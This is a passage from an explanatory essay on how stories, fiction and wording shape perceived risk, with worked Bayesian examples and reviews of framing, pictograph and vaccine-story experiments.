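| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
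| Satellites: support for policy | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Science funding: support for policy | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

When people wrote a story about themselves, both risks felt much closer to them, but the writing had a large effect on policy support only for satellites. The experts' stories also made the risks feel closer, by around half a standard deviation, but had little or no effect on policy support. Their story about science was less comparable because it described a girl whose cancer had been cured rather than the effects of cuts.

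Ashkinaze and colleagues think satellites produced the larger change because few people had firm opinions about them. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject. The Harvard audience showed the same pattern, which gives some support to the idea that a story or talk has the most influence on people who have not yet made up their minds. That idea would also help explain why months of argument had so little effect on specialists and superforecasters.

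The effect on closeness is partly built into the questions, because people rated how well they could imagine the results of an attack just after spending seven minutes imagining them. The effect on policy views is more impressive, since those questions covered spending priorities and willingness to vote against a politician who cut the budget. Even so, people answered immediately after writing, and the researchers were testing a system they had designed. They did not separate the effect of the personal details from the effect of writing, so a similar exercise without AI might work as well.

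Some participants did not believe their own stories. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite scenario, making up 29 of 78 substantive criticisms, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Participants may have reacted like the British filmgoers, who became more concerned about climate change while thinking extreme events less likely. The study could not detect this because Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask participants how likely they thought an attack was.

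## When should a story change a risk estimate, and what reduces the rest of its influence?

A true story is evidence that a harm is common only if people would be less likely to hear it if the harm were rare. Most stories that reach the public are weak evidence that a harm is common, because someone picked them for their drama. They can still show that a harm is possible, how it happens and how bad it can be. Some ways of presenting statistics reduce the influence of stories and wording, but researchers have tested them mostly on hypothetical choices and seldom on perceived risk.

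### What one case is worth

Suppose a doctor thinks a vaccine probably causes an adverse event in 5% of people, but gives a 20% chance to the possibility that the true rate is 10%. She picks one vaccinated patient at random from her files and finds that this patient had an adverse event. The probability of this was 0.10 if the higher rate is correct and 0.05 if the lower one is. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new credence, or degree of belief, in the higher rate:

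(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.02 / 0.06 ≈ 0.33.

Her credence in the 10% rate rises from 20% to 33%, but her best estimate of the rate, the average of 5% and 10% weighted by her credences, rises only from 6.0% to 6.7%. If the patient had been unharmed, her credence in the 10% rate would have fallen to 19%. When harm is rare, one bad case therefore deserves more weight than one good case.

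Now suppose she reads about the patient in a newspaper, and the reporter had searched 1,000 vaccinated people for the worst reaction. The reporter would almost certainly have found an adverse event at either rate, so her credence in the higher rate should stay at about 20%. If the reporter had searched only 20 people, the chance of finding at least one adverse event would be 64% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one, so her credence should rise to about 25%.

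Selection also affects how to judge the students in the experiment by Betsch and colleagues. Some of them read 20 forum reports, eight of which described adverse events. If the doctor saw eight adverse events among 20 randomly chosen patients, her credence in the 10% rate would rise to 97%, and she would have good reason to suspect that even 10% was too low. But someone who has spent a week in bed has more reason to post on a forum than someone who felt fine, so how strongly the students should have reacted depends partly on how they thought the reports had ended up on the forum.

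How much a story should change an estimate also depends on the strength of the statistic. If 50 of the 1,000 people in a trial had adverse events, someone who began with even odds between a 5% rate and a 10% rate should put the chance of the 10% rate at about 1 in 18 million. Hearing about one randomly chosen adverse case should double that to about 1 in 9 million. After a large trial, readers have more reason to doubt whether the participants resemble them than whether the measured rate is accurate. A story about a patient who shares the reader's allergy is a good reason to look for the rate among people with that allergy.

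Even a story chosen for its drama can correct someone who thought a harm was impossible, though the harm may still be as rare as one in ten million. Readers can also learn a precaution from a story, such as waiting before driving home from the clinic because another patient fainted at the wheel. A story can also give them a better idea of how unpleasant a reaction would be, which may properly affect their choice. But choosing stories for their drama distorts this idea too, because the worst reaction among 1,000 people is a poor guide to the typical one. A reader who still puts the chance of an adverse event at 5%, but now imagines that every such event is like the one in the newspaper, will overreact.

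### Invented stories

An invented story is not a sample of real events. A novelist can make a character fall ill whether the true rate is 10%, 5% or zero, so the illness gives readers no reason to prefer one rate to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, calls the mistake of treating fiction as a sample "generalization from fictional evidence". *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003.

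In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky argues that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that films don't show humanity going extinct without warning. Bostrom said this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an invasion of monsters, but that it would be less fun to watch.

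Yudkowsky argues that correcting for the demands of entertainment would not be enough, because a story follows a single course of events. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, and admit to not knowing about the rest, but a novelist has to decide what happens. The reader receives dozens of specific guesses as if they were one, although each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

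Yudkowsky also thinks the hardest part of an open question is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. He measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Singling out one possibility from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the set to four. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like a particular film has skipped the 98 bits that might have justified considering that possibility.

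Yudkowsky's evidence that people make this mistake is anecdotal. When he brings up very intelligent machines, people ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" They don't believe the film, but they use it as if it were a historical case. Yudkowsky once did something similar himself. When someone called a character in a Vernor Vinge novel unimpressive, he replied that the character had lost most of his hardware.

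The experiments described earlier support part of his argument. Stories about the wrong company still moved people's estimates by about four percentage points. But British filmgoers thought extreme weather less likely after seeing a disaster film, so a vivid plot does not always make similar events seem more likely.

Yudkowsky allows that fiction can sometimes count as evidence. If a novelist who knows the subject builds a serious forecast into a plot, the forecast deserves some weight as an expert's opinion. However, the novelist may have chosen the predicted event only because it made a better story.

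Consultants who run scenario exercises could reply that they use stories to reveal possibilities nobody had considered, not as samples. This is a good defence of the stories, but not of every estimate people make after reading them. Suppose an emergency planner has thought only of bad weather and equipment failure, and puts the chance of a week-long power cut next year at 2%. The planner then reads a novel in which a solar storm disables the grid, looks up the history of such storms, and decides that they add 0.5 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.) The estimate should rise to 2.5%, because although the novel prompted the search, the size of the increase came from the historical record. If the record had supported an increase of only 0.01 points, the planner should have added 0.01, however gripping the novel was.

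The same planner may have overlooked several other causes that no novelist has written about. Yudkowsky considers this the worst effect of borrowing from fiction, because people who start from someone else's imagination tend to stop using their own. The novel is more useful for starting a list of overlooked causes than for debating whether its plot is realistic.

### Giving both descriptions

One remedy for one-sided wording is to state the good and bad outcomes together. Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, described the disease problem to one group in terms of survival, to a second in terms of deaths, and to a third in terms of both. The first two groups differed about as much as Tversky and Kahneman's had, while the third had no clear preference. Druckman proposed using the third group's choices as a baseline, assuming they show what people prefer when no single frame has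 influenced them.

Gaines used the same three formats in his pandemic survey, and his results cast doubt on that assumption. More people chose the certain option after reading both descriptions than after reading either one alone. The difference between the combined version and the lives-saved version was small (p = 0.03). For the combined version and the deaths version, the data were about 82 times as likely if the two had different effects as if they had the same effect. If the lives-saved wording pushes people towards the certain option and the deaths wording pushes them towards the gamble, a neutral baseline should fall between the two, so the combined wording may have an effect of its own. Using it still prevents a writer from picking whichever single description suits their purpose.

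Complete descriptions do not remove the effect of wording either, although they more than halved it in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*. Earlier studies had typically found no effect when descriptions were complete. The newer experiment assigned many more people than usual to the complete descriptions, to give it an 84% chance of detecting a small effect. It also used choices about crops, wildfire and an investment as well as a disease.

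*Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, a randomised trial, tested how wording affects a judgement rather than a choice. Doctors and patients read about a new drug that raised survival from 94% to 96% but caused more side effects. The table shows the percentage who rated the new drug as more effective than the old one.

| How the trial described the benefit | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
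| 96% survive, compared with 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die, compared with 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths fall by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three descriptions | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Calling the new drug more effective was correct, since more people survived with it. But the same facts should not persuade half of the doctors in one version and nearly all of them in another, and the doctors' training did not obviously protect them from this effect. A reduction of "a third" sounds impressive partly because it leaves out the starting risk. A fall from six deaths in a million to four is also a reduction of a third. The relative figure had much less influence when people were also given the absolute figures.

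Absolute numbers are easiest to compare if they share a denominator. Betsch and colleagues describe research in which people tended to prefer a 9 in 100 chance of winning to a 1 in 10 chance, because they paid too little attention to the denominators. PIF, the Patient Information Forum in Britain, recommends giving both outcomes out of the same total, for example by telling patients that treatment will succeed for 97 out of 100 people and fail for 3 out of 100. This doesn't make the numbers neutral, because the clinicians who read that 10 of every 100 patients would be violent were more alarmed than those who read "10%". A writer should therefore also use the same format for every option.

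Readers may not welcome the longer version, which gives both framings. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports focus groups on statements such as an 80% chance that exposure to a substance is within the safe level, or a 20% chance that it is above it. No group had a majority that preferred a statement with both framings. The agency warns that it tested alternative framings of only one statement, on a small sample. People may also understand a format better without liking it, so the finding is not a strong reason to leave out half of the information.

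### Pictures beside testimonials

The best-supported way to reduce the influence of stories on choices is a pictograph, a grid of symbols that shows how many people in a group have each outcome. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, tested pictographs on prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit airport. Participants imagined having angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and chose between bypass surgery, which cured 75% of patients, and balloon angioplasty, which cured 50%. They also read accounts by imaginary patients, in which the proportion of successes either matched the cure rates or did not.

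The table gives the percentage who chose bypass surgery in the first study.

| How people learned the cure rates | Accounts matched the rates | Accounts did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 41% | 20% |
| Pictograph and quiz | 38% | 44% |

Unrepresentative accounts halved the number of people who chose bypass surgery when prose was used, but made no significant difference when the pictograph and quiz were used. The reported test statistics imply roughly 140 people in each group, so the halving is very unlikely to be due to chance.

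The pictograph and quiz seem to have reduced the influence of the unrepresentative stories rather than promoted surgery in general. Among people who read stories that matched the cure rates, slightly fewer chose surgery, the more successful operation, after seeing the pictograph than after reading prose.

The second study tested the two parts of the remedy separately. The quiz on the trade-off between the treatments did not help, with 27% choosing bypass after taking it and 28% without it. The pictograph raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%. (The abstract gives a p-value below 0.001 for that increase, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.01.) Slides on the experiment from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the pictograph as a more vivid statistic and leave open why it works. It may help people understand the cure rates, or give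 the statistic some of the concreteness that stories already have.

There is less evidence that pictographs reduce a story's effect on perceived risk. The students in the vaccine experiment saw one beside the rate of adverse events, and bad reports still alarmed them, though perhaps less than without it. Fagerlin and colleagues used treatments that cured half or three quarters of patients, and a pictograph may help less when the outcome is so rare that hardly any symbols are a different colour.

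### More thought and more skill

Telling people to think harder has less reliable support. Druckman's *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001) reviews experiments in which the effect of equivalence framing was smaller among people who thought briefly about their decision, and tended to disappear when people had to give a reason for it. In a 1998 experiment he cites, the disease problem produced the usual framing effect when researchers called it medical research, but no effect when they called it statistical research. The second label may have led people to pay attention to the numbers. Most of this work dates from before researchers routinely registered their plans, and Druckman described the overall evidence on equivalence framing as mixed.

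More thought doesn't necessarily make people respond better to statistics. The lesson about identifiable victims reduced gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts prompted by statistics, and testing people on the vaccine table didn't make their ratings follow the rates more closely. Asking directly for a probability first has worked better, at least for perceived risk.

People can also resist a frame when they have other information to guide their choice. Druckman gave students the disease problem with either neutral labels or the names of political parties on the programmes. With neutral labels, 68% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 24% when they read about deaths, a gap of 44 points. The gap fell to 15 points (74% and 59%) when the student's own party backed the certain programme and the other party backed the gamble, and to 11 points (29% and 18%) when the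 parties were swapped. But in the lives-saved version, swapping the parties reduced support for the certain programme by 45 points, from 74% to 29%. The party labels had largely replaced the effect of the wording with another effect of about the same size. Following the party could be sensible if the students had good reason to trust it on public health, which the experiment did not test.

Skill with numbers may protect people from some framing effects. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin asked people to rate each option separately in five versions of the disease problem, as well as choose between the options. Among people with weaker numerical skills, the wording had a large effect on choices beyond what their ratings could explain. Yet the differences Kühberger reports between people with different numerical skills or thinking styles are small or inconsistent.

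In the vaccine experiments, numerical skill reduced the influence of stories just as inconsistently. In the first 2015 experiment, the more numerate students relied more on the stated rate when they described the likelihood in words. The researchers measured existing skills rather than teaching them, so these results don't show that a statistics course would help.

People can also reframe an issue for themselves, so the effects of framing are not inevitable, as Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in their review. A reader who sees "200 saved" can write "400 die" beside it, though remembering to do so is difficult.

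### A tanker outside a school

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to reroute tankers, which would cost £50,000 a year. A consultant gives the council an invented scenario in which a tanker overturns outside a primary school and leaks chlorine, which drifts into the playground and kills 30 children. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

The scenario doesn't include how often tankers leak, so the councillors start with records from similar roads before they discuss how frightening a leak would be. The records show one serious leak for every 10 million journeys. With 2,000 tankers passing the school each year, the chance of a leak is 2 in 10,000 a year. If a form had accepted only whole percentages, the councillors might have written 1%, which is 50 times too high. Stated both ways, the risk means that in every 10,000 years of current traffic, they can expect 9,998 years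 without a leak and two years with one. A page of 10,000 dots with two of them red could show this risk, which is too small to show on a grid of 100 squares.

The scenario needs more than a leak. If a fifth of the tankers pass during school hours, and the wind blows towards the playground a quarter of the time, one leak in 20 would match it, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. The councillors also have to count the leaks that nobody wrote a story about. If those kill one person on average, the expected deaths over 10,000 years are

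0.1 × 30 + 1.9 × 1 = 4.9.

Using the other road would cost £500 million over that period, or about £100 million for each death prevented, even if the new route were perfectly safe.

The scenario is more useful for showing how the harm would happen. Most of the expected deaths come from leaks during school hours, so the council could keep the road open and ask the drivers to pass at other times. If that cost £1,000 a year and left the total number of leaks unchanged, it would prevent about 2.9 deaths over 10,000 years, at roughly £3.4 million each. If leaks were really ten times as common as the records suggest, the cost per death prevented would fall to a tenth for both options, and changing the timetable would still cost less. The consultant's story gives the council no reason to raise its estimate of the leak rate, though an actual leak on that road last year would.
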